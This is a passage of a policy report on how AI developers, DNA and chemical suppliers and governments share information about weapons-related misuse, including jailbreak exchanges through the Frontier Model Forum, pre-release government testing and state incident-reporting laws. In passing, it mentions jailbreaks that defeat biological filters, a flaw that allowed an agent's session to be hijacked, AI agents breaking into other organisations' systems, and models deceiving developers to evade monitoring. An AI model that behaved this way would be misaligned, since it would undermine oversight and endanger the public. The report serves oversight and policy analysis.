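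The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary. However, the Terrorism Act 2000 requires anyone who believes that a customer is planning a terrorist attack to report it, whatever they sell.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of synthetic DNA and other listed products to check that customers have a legitimate need and to report suspicious transactions, regardless of who funds the research. These duties would begin only after the European Parliament and the member states agree on a law.

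Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories. This seems likely for large exporters, but the rules would do little about small suppliers that sell only in their own countries, and an attacker might choose one of those.

### Chemical sales

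The EU has a stricter system for chemicals that can be used to make home-made explosives. Under Regulation 2019/1148, a business or online marketplace that has reasonable grounds to suspect a purchase or attempted purchase must tell a national contact point within 24 hours and identify the customer if it can. Grounds for suspicion include a buyer who can't explain what the chemical is for or who won't prove their identity. The 24 hours start when the seller concludes that the transaction is suspicious, so staff have time to think about an odd request first.

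Great Britain has a similar 24-hour duty under the Poisons Act 1972, as amended. The Act covers certain poisons as well as ingredients of explosives, so it is more relevant to chemical weapons than the EU regulation is.

The United States does not generally require chemical sellers to report suspicious transactions. Sellers of chemicals used to make illegal drugs must report unusual transactions to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but that law is aimed at drug producers. The main federal programme against chemical terrorism was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which required more than 3,000 high-risk sites to guard against theft and sabotage. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, inspected the sites and checked workers' names against the terrorist watch list. Congress let the programme lapse on 28 July 2023, and no law appears to have restored it. CISA still advises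 sites that ask for help, but it can no longer enforce the programme's rules.

Reviving CFATS would make chemicals harder to steal. It wouldn't create a British-style duty to report suspicious customers, because the programme regulated sites that held dangerous chemicals and never covered most shops.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. It receives declarations from governments about their chemical industries, inspects declared sites and can investigate alleged use of chemical weapons. Only a member state can demand a surprise inspection in another country, and no state is known to have done so. An AI developer could write to the OPCW about a suspicious user, but the organisation has no police powers. The developer would do better to tell its own government, which could raise the matter with the other country or the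 OPCW. The treaty that bans biological weapons created no inspectorate, so biological threats have no equivalent route.

| What someone notices | Who can report it | Is the report compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| A suspicious DNA order from a private US customer | The supplier, to the FBI | No |
| A suspicious DNA order from a federally funded US customer | The screener and the supplier, to federal authorities such as the FBI | Yes for approved suppliers, once the 2026 policy takes full effect |
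| A suspicious DNA order in Britain | The supplier, to the police | No, unless it reveals a terrorist plan |
| A suspicious purchase of explosives ingredients in the EU | The seller or online marketplace, to a national contact point | Yes, within 24 hours |
| A suspicious purchase of regulated poisons in Great Britain | The seller, to the authorities | Yes, within 24 hours |
| Theft or loss of a listed dangerous pathogen from a US laboratory | The laboratory, to its federal regulator | Yes, immediately |

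All of these channels start with a physical product. AI developers don't sell these products, so the duties don't apply to them. The officials who receive the reports have no routine way to learn what a customer asked a chatbot.

### A banned user orders DNA

In a hypothetical example of that separation, a man in Ohio who does not work for a laboratory asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus and how to buy DNA without attracting attention. The developer's reviewers read the conversations and ban him. Three months later, he orders DNA from a company that does not know about the ban.

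| Event | Who knows what | Whom they could tell | Where the information stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer bans the man | The developer has his conversations and the name on his payment card | The FBI, if an exception to the privacy law applies | With the developer, if it makes no referral |
| He orders DNA from supplier A | The supplier has his name, address and order | It has no register of banned users to consult | The supplier can't learn of the ban |
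| Supplier A's software flags the order, and staff refuse it | The supplier also has his explanation | The FBI, voluntarily | With the supplier, if it only refuses |
| He tries supplier B, which doesn't screen | B has only an ordinary-looking order | A could have warned B, at some legal risk | With supplier A |
| Supplier A calls the FBI | The FBI knows about the refused order | It could ask a court for a warrant for his chatbot conversations | With the FBI, if it doesn't know which chatbot he used |

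The developer could in theory warn DNA suppliers directly. It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. If it does, it restricts sharing a customer's name with the government more than with a private company, and it bars sharing the contents of conversations with either without a valid exception. The Act might therefore allow the developer to tell a supplier that it had banned this man, but not why. The developer's own privacy policy or a state law might still forbid this disclosure, and the man might sue for defamation.

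A direct warning would also be a bad idea. The developer doesn't know where the man will shop, so it would have to name him to every supplier. If he turned out to be a novelist, dozens of companies would have a false accusation on file and he might never find out. EU data protection law makes private blacklists of suspected criminals particularly hard to justify.

Supplier A faces different risks if it warns supplier B. The Stored Communications Act is unlikely to prevent the warning, because an order for DNA is a business record, not a message that the supplier carries for someone else. But the customer could sue, and competitors that agree to turn away the same customer could face antitrust scrutiny. CISA 2015 removes both risks for companies that exchange technical warnings about hackers, but DNA suppliers have no such protection when they share warnings about customers.

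The FBI could warn the suppliers itself, but naming a suspect could reveal its investigation, and privacy law limits what agencies may disclose about individuals. The FBI can more easily describe a method, such as a false company name that several buyers have used.

The FBI is therefore the only body likely to connect the two halves of the case, and it can do so only if the developer and supplier A both report. Neither report proves much alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers ban 2,000 people over such questions and that two of them are preparing a weapon. One of the two places an order that a supplier refuses, and so do five of the harmless users, perhaps because they are amateur biologists. The FBI could not investigate 2,000 people thoroughly, but it could look closely at the six who appear in both sets of reports. It would still miss the other dangerous user, whose orders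 raised no suspicion.

### A biological counterpart to CISA 2015

CISA 2015 defines what information companies may share, sets up a government process for sharing it, and protects companies that use that process. A law on sharing information about biological threats would need the same three parts.

AI developers need a named recipient for their reports. The FBI is the best candidate for reports about people, because suppliers already contact it and it will receive flagged orders under the 2026 policy. An intelligence hub, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes, would be better able to recognise a foreign weapons programme, but US intelligence agencies face strict limits on collecting information about Americans. The FBI could pass foreign cases to those agencies. Reports of jailbreaks and other safeguard failures should go to technical staff, because FBI field agents can't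 fix them.

Congress would also have to define what companies may share. The definition could cover information needed to describe an attempt to obtain, make or alter a biological agent to cause harm, or a way to bypass an AI model's safeguards or the screening of a DNA order. This would include a user's request for help deceiving a DNA supplier, but not a question about how a virus spreads. It would also include jailbreaks that defeat a biological filter, which CISA 2015 probably doesn't cover.

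A safe harbour would protect companies that shared information about biological and chemical threats in good faith. It would need to override conflicting privacy laws, as CISA 2015 does, or developers would still hesitate to report a slow project that isn't clearly an emergency. It would also need that Act's other protections, such as the antitrust exemption, so that suppliers could exchange warnings.

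The cyber law can't simply be copied for biological and chemical threats, because it relies on sharing information without identifying people. A bank can block a malicious web address without knowing who owns it, so Congress could require companies to remove personal details that have nothing to do with the threat. In the Ohio case, only the man's name connects the chatbot to the DNA order, so a report without it would be almost useless to the FBI.

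Congress could address this by setting different rules for sharing methods and identities. Companies could share a method with developers, suppliers and government if they removed all names. They could share a person's identity only with the FBI, and only after a trained reviewer had found evidence of preparation. Supplier B would then learn how buyers like the man disguise their orders, without learning that he was one of them.

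### Objections to a safe harbour

Privacy is the most serious concern. The law would let a company hand a customer's conversations to the police without a warrant, and would make it harder for that customer to sue if the company was wrong. Congress could limit the harm by restricting what the FBI may do with the reports, setting a deadline for deleting those that lead nowhere, and having an independent inspector read a sample. It could also deny protection to companies that report recklessly or leave out the parts of a conversation that favour the user. Some innocent people would still come under investigation, which is a good reason to require evidence of preparation before anyone shares a name.

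Companies may also have little to share. Biological attacks are very rare, and nobody appears to have published a case in which a developer and a DNA supplier each held half of the evidence about an attacker, so Congress would be relying on a plausible scenario. But rarity also makes the information more valuable, because a company that sees one such case in ten years can't learn from its own experience. Anthropic's account of the chikungunya and orthopoxvirus applications suggests that ambiguous cases do arise. The law would also impose little burden if companies seldom used it. Congress could require a yearly count of reports and of how many proved useful, which would show whether companies had much worth sharing.

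The number of false matches depends partly on how many people are compared. Suppose two unrelated people had a one-in-a-million chance of seeming to be the same person. If the FBI compared 2,000 banned users with 500,000 customers of DNA companies, it would make a billion comparisons and get about 1,000 false matches. If it instead compared the banned users with 500 people whose orders suppliers had refused, it would make a million comparisons and get about one. A law should therefore allow companies to report suspicious cases but prohibit them from handing over their customer lists.

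Even with better matching, a correct match will often point to a scientist doing ordinary work, because biologists ask chatbots about biology and also buy DNA. The FBI would have to treat a match as a reason to call the person's university, which could settle most cases in a few minutes. Independent researchers have nobody to vouch for them, so they would bear more of the burden of these checks.

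There is a case for the law even though a developer can already call the FBI in an emergency, which some lawyers may think is enough. The emergency exception fits the Ohio case poorly because the man may be months from having anything dangerous, and it doesn't help one supplier warn another.

There is a strong case for protecting companies that exchange screening methods, because this puts few people's privacy at risk and would help every company that screens. Whether they should also share names depends on how well reviewers can recognise preparation for an attack, and Congress should write that provision narrowly.

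### What the current bills would do

The most developed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules making suppliers screen orders and customers, including private ones. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, lists fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations.

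According to the same summary, suppliers would have to support a system that detects orders split between companies while protecting customers' privacy. This could partly close the gap between suppliers A and B if the system also detected customers who tried another supplier after being refused. Neither supplier would learn about the chatbot ban from it, and the published summaries of the bill mention no protection for AI developers that report users.

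Several large suppliers, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, support the bill, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. They have a commercial reason to support it because they already pay for screening and compete with companies that don't. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed the joint letter in favour of mandatory screening, which also asked Congress to require records that investigators could use. These requirements would apply to DNA companies, not to the three executives' own companies.

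In September OpenAI endorsed three more biology bills, which it said would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* lists the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act, but doesn't describe their provisions. The titles of the two data bills match recommendations made in 2025 by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. The commission wanted a single point of access to good biological data for researchers, and standards to make such data usable by AI models. Neither recommendation concerns reports about suspicious users. Judging only by its title, which is weak evidence, the Scale Biology Act seems to be a measure to expand biotechnology.

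OpenAI also backed a provision of the Frontier Act that would place independent evaluators inside leading AI companies. The newspaper describes their job as assessing the safety of models, though they might also notice if a company was ignoring dangerous users.

Two other bills from September are meant to protect biotechnology from malicious actors, such as hackers who steal genetic data, but they don't deal with customers who misuse what a biotechnology company sells. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that one would have the Department of Homeland Security plan how to protect the biotechnology industry, and the other would have CISA protect genetic data. The first would require the department to identify the industry's information-sharing organisations, which might later make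 useful members of a biological exchange.

Any of these bills that hasn't passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, a similar House bill, to combine the two and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. A safe harbour would fit well in that bill, because the sponsors will already have to decide who receives suppliers' reports and what those reports should contain.

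## What developers share with each other and with government testers

Six AI developers have had an established channel for sharing information with each other since March 2025, although developers have none with the companies that sell DNA. The six exchange jailbreaks, attackers' methods and findings about dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they belong to. Several developers also let government testers examine new models before release. All of this is voluntary, and outsiders can see little of it. The White House finished its rules for early access to models in August 2026 but has apparently still not published them. Even less is public about what governments tell developers.

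### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the agreement. It covers three kinds of information, which the Forum defines by how they relate to the models. The last column applies each definition to a hypothetical case in which a user tricks a model into giving advice about a toxin.

| Category | What it covers | The toxin case |
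|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks | The trick fits |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | The user probably fits, because the trick manipulated the model |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons | A finding that the model gives expert advice on toxins fits |

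The definition of threats covers only threats to the models. Someone who directly asks for help with a weapon, and gets it because the filter is poor, hasn't broken into or manipulated anything. The filter's failure counts as a vulnerability, but the person doesn't clearly fit any category. Members could read the definition broadly, since the Forum's examples include "potential threat actors", and they can also warn each other outside the agreement. But a company's lawyers would probably approve sharing a jailbreak more readily than sharing a customer's name, so a user banned by one member may have little trouble opening an account with another.

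The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including detecting attackers, testing models and fixing weaknesses. For example, if Google DeepMind received prompts that got past OpenAI's biological filter, it would be allowed to test them on Gemini and train Gemini to resist similar ones, but not to use them to improve Gemini's general ability in biology. These purposes can be hard to separate, because training a model to recognise dangerous biology may also improve its understanding of biology in general. The Forum has not explained who checks that members follow the limits.

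Competitors need rules like these because antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Telling a rival about a jailbreak doesn't harm competition, but disclosing the date the affected model will go on sale might. The Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to define what members could share. It says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance, but it doesn't describe them in any detail. Although a contract can oblige members to protect each other's trade secrets, it can't exempt them from antitrust law. The antitrust exemption in CISA 2015 may not cover most jailbreaks.

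The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures in the first year. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. These may prove more valuable than any single warning, because a common set of questions lets companies find out where their filters differ. If one company's model refuses a borderline question about a virus and another's answers it, a careful user soon learns which model to ask, and the chikungunya platform automated that choice.

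The update contains no information on how often members exchanged warnings, how many jailbreaks they shared, how quickly they fixed them or whether a warning ever stopped an attack. It also cites no independent assessment. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not describe any.

### Copying as a test of the agreement

Safety and commercial interests are hardest to separate when a rival copies a model through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but a rival can do it without permission by sending another company's model huge numbers of prompts. According to press reports in April 2026, US developers had begun exchanging information about such copying.

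The Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in June that unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale was a security threat, because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If the copier releases it openly, criminals can use it without any developer seeing what they ask.

This is a good reason to share information, but the companies would also lose customers to a cheap copy. If the copier had added strong safeguards, the companies' safety reason for sharing would be much weaker, but their commercial reason would be just as strong. Whether they would still share the information in that case would help separate the two motives.

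The agreement covers unauthorised access, so it seems to allow companies to share signs of a copying operation, such as patterns across accounts. A pact to refuse the same customers would be much harder to defend as safety work. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The companies' lawyers may therefore be unsure what the law allows.

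### What government testers receive and return

Government testers can look for weaknesses before attackers find them and ask weapons specialists whether a model's answer is dangerous. The main American tester is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

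Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A less authoritative source, Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, also names xAI as a participant, but not Amazon or Meta.

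In return, a developer gets a private account of what the testers found. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

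The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on voluntary access. OpenAI gave AISI models with some protections removed and unreleased versions of its biological safeguards, and AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Testing the public product shows whether the safeguards hold, but testers need a model without them to see how much harm would be possible if they failed. Neither government needs a developer's permission to test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because testers can download it.

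AISI publishes many of its results, so hospitals and foreign governments can learn from them too. But if a developer can withdraw access, testers might soften their public findings to keep the relationship. Nobody appears to have documented a case of this, and AISI has published several findings that developers would not have welcomed.

The American centre has stopped publishing its regular assessments and has no permanent director, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's rewrite of another outlet's report. The article also puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, much less than its British counterpart gets, and reports that staff now answer informally to a White House office. The public can't tell whether testers are still sending private findings to developers.

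The centre recently developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with the company Scale AI. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, whereas most earlier tests used openly harmful requests. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models. The models got about half right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a question as one that could be dual-use. The test adds some much-needed evidence on chemistry, but it scores models working alone, so it doesn't measure uplift.

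### The TRAINS taskforce

NIST's own staff can't be expected to know how to build a nuclear device or what a foreign hacking unit is attempting. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce gives the centre access to people who do. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, which joined in November 2024:

- the Pentagon, with its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
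- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- the cybersecurity agency CISA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security
- the National Institutes of Health

The centre chairs the taskforce, which develops tests, assesses risks and attacks models to find weaknesses. Its subjects include chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, but NIST doesn't name the newer ones.

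The FBI was not on the original list. It receives reports about suspicious DNA orders and chatbot users, so its agents know what suspects try to obtain. Without that knowledge, testers might focus on spectacular scenarios and miss the questions that real suspects ask. The FBI may have joined since then, or it may advise the testers informally.

### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump created another route to early access on 2 June 2026, run mainly by security agencies. It comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409 and is separate from Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

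1. The government develops classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

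The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Section 3 also says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could fit the review into their other preparations for a launch, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He added that the framework should apply only to models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability, not to new versions of existing ones. AISI's results suggest caution about exempting new versions, because Claude Mythos Preview improved at hacking between versions with the same name.

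Thirty days should be enough for automated hacking tests if the tests already exist. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra less than two days, even on AISI's hardest simulated network. Trials with people, such as the eight-week laboratory trial of novices, take longer.

The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, which is a more serious limitation. A model that could help design a biological virus would not qualify as a covered model unless it was also good at hacking. The older agreements with NIST cover biology and chemistry, but under the order the NSA makes the final decision on which models are covered, and NIST is only consulted.

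Whether the process is fully voluntary is debatable. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that companies may feel almost obliged to take part, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputations. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, which gave other companies a strong reason to accept a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also points out that government systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers.

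### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to design the detailed framework. The White House said on 3 August that they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials went through the document with selected companies the next day. Officials had no plans to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and no official text appears to have come out since.

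What is known comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported these provisions:

- A covered model is closed, state of the art and a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms.
- Open models are excluded.
- During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it.
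- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models. Test results from these models are more relevant to what the public will use, but companies have less time to fix a serious problem before launch.

Excluding open models is a weakness in a security programme, because a government warning is most valuable before a model's files become public. Open models have so far scored below the best closed ones in hacking tests, so the exclusion may matter little today, but it would matter much more if an open model overtook them.

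Even the invited companies lack a reliable copy of the rules. Officials shared a draft and received corrections from industry, but they did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, according to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026). Companies therefore had to rely largely on memory. Sources told Axios they still didn't know how to engage the government or who would review their models, and one summarised the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

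Keeping the test questions secret makes sense. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models can learn widely distributed tests, so a published question soon stops measuring anything. Some questions could also reveal what the NSA knows about foreign hackers. But an attacker would gain nothing from learning which office a company should call or how officials choose trusted partners. Companies that weren't invited need this information, because they may have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they haven't seen. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warn the government may be quietly giving some companies a head start.

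The Forum may now take on part of the work. On 3 December, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Forum and that their plans must cover biological as well as cyber security. Nvidia and SpaceX were not Forum members in May, so the Forum will have to work with companies outside its original agreement.

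### What governments tell developers

Tests show a developer what its model can do, but not who is trying to misuse it. Governments may know, but much of that information is classified. An official can share a classified report only with a company employee who has a security clearance, a specific need for the information and a secure place to read it. Getting a clearance requires government sponsorship and a background investigation. The employee can't tell uncleared colleagues what the report contained, even if they maintain the filter that should change because of it.

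Officials can avoid some of this by writing an unclassified summary. Suppose an informant reveals that scientists in a foreign weapons programme disguise their work as research on a cattle vaccine. An agency could tell developers to check requests that use this cover story more carefully, without mentioning the informant. But if only one programme uses the story, the summary might still expose the informant. If officials leave out the story too, the summary contains only a general warning about biology, which gives developers no new information.

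The law supports this exchange more in cybersecurity than in biology. CISA 2015 requires agencies to have procedures for sharing classified threat indicators with cleared people in companies, and for declassifying indicators so that others can use them. No equivalent duty appears to exist for biological threats. Anthropic has built a nuclear classifier with a US agency, which shows that cooperation on a particular filter is possible, but this is different from agencies regularly warning companies about who is seeking a weapon.

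Trump's June policies make only limited promises about sharing information with developers. Section 3 directs agencies to share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials can withhold them. A developer could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which ability worried the NSA. A presidential memorandum three days later directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include information sharing and joint testing. Because the memorandum's stated aim is to protect the technology, developers might hear more about spies trying to steal their models than about misuse by customers.

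Two days after the order, Meserole testified that the government should strengthen the channels companies already had, including those with CAISI, and clarify the law. He did not ask for more clearances or secret briefings. His request on export controls matters in practice because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and under US rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign employee can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies had given to agencies voluntarily.

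Rebecca Hersman, the former Pentagon official, puts more weight on threat intelligence. Companies may want it as much as she thinks they do but prefer not to discuss it at a public hearing. They may also not know what they are missing, because a developer notices when its lawyers block an exchange but not when an agency doesn't send a warning.

### Private sharing and the public

A critic could object that when six competitors privately tell each other about their models' weaknesses, they keep those weaknesses from everyone else. A hospital choosing an AI product can't learn that several models have the same flaw, which their makers have known about for months. Journalists and legislators can't tell whether the companies fix problems quickly, and smaller developers may be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks without hearing of them.

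The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. If they had to publish everything they told each other, they would probably tell each other less, and the public would learn no more. Publishing a jailbreak early can also help attackers use it before anyone has blocked it. The Forum treats voluntary sharing as separate from formal incident reporting, so companies could share information privately and still be required to report serious harm to the authorities.

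This is a convincing reason to keep the details of a new jailbreak secret, but not to withhold every figure about how the exchange works. Publication deadlines like those for software flaws would suit jailbreaks badly because attackers can adapt old ones, but the Forum could publish totals. If it reported, for example, that members exchanged 60 jailbreaks in a year and fixed 45 of them within a month, attackers would learn almost nothing useful, and outsiders could judge whether the exchange was working.

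The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, which would partly address the complaint about smaller companies. But adding members increases the risk of a leak, so the Forum might start with warnings that explain how to fix a weakness but omit the prompts that exploit it.

The nuclear industry, which the Forum mentions as a source of lessons, has combined private sharing with public oversight. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators created an institute that evaluates their plants and shares lessons among them. The institute keeps its evaluations confidential, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects the plants and publishes the results. The United States has no similar regulator for AI. Until it does, an independent reviewer with access to the Forum's records could at least check how quickly members act on warnings and whether they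 use each other's information only for safety.

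## When the law requires an incident report

A developer can legally leave the Frontier Model Forum or turn away government testers, but some laws require it to report serious incidents. California has required these reports since January 2026, New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027, and the EU has a similar duty. The state laws apply mostly after people have died or been injured, so they don't require a report about someone who gets weapons instructions from a chatbot and harms nobody. They also probably wouldn't have covered two incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems.

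### Five laws compared

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the text of California's law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form in March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought its definitions closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

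The EU's AI Act states its reporting duty in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the developers that sign it. The fifth law is the US federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which covers cyber incidents in general. Its duties begin only after CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, publishes a final rule. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that it was still under review on 11 November.

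| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Awaiting final rule |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Under the 2024 proposal, larger organisations in 16 critical sectors and some smaller ones |
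| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A serious incident, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
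| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | CISA |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records law, with limits on use in enforcement |
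| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Subpoena and possible referral to the Justice Department |

All developers of models above the states' size threshold must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, can be fined for not reporting. For a company just above that revenue threshold, the highest fine for a first violation is 0.2% of its revenue.

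The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

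The second event is the most likely to involve misuse. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A poisoning that killed ten people would therefore probably not qualify, even if a chatbot had supplied the method.

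The condition about human oversight could exclude most AI-assisted hacking. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did most of the tactical work. If a similar campaign caused $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that the attackers had supervised the model and that it did not have to report the attack. This makes reports under the state laws a poor source of information about hackers.

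All three states set a shorter deadline of 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But this deadline applies only once something qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it would rarely cover an attack that a user was still planning.

### When the clock starts

New York and Illinois could receive a report more than 12 days before California, because their 72-hour period may also start earlier than California's 15-day period. Suppose a developer finds strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March. In New York and Illinois, it has a reasonable belief on 1 March that an incident occurred, so it must report by 4 March. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April.

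Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report that began only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators persuaded her to accept the earlier trigger. They were right to insist on it, because a company often needs weeks to confirm what happened, and the authorities may be able to help in the meantime. All three states let a developer amend its first report, so an early report doesn't have to be complete.

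In the EU, a single death can count as a serious incident, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts on the day the developer learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. A developer that hasn't signed the code must still report "without undue delay", which leaves more room to argue about whether a report was late.

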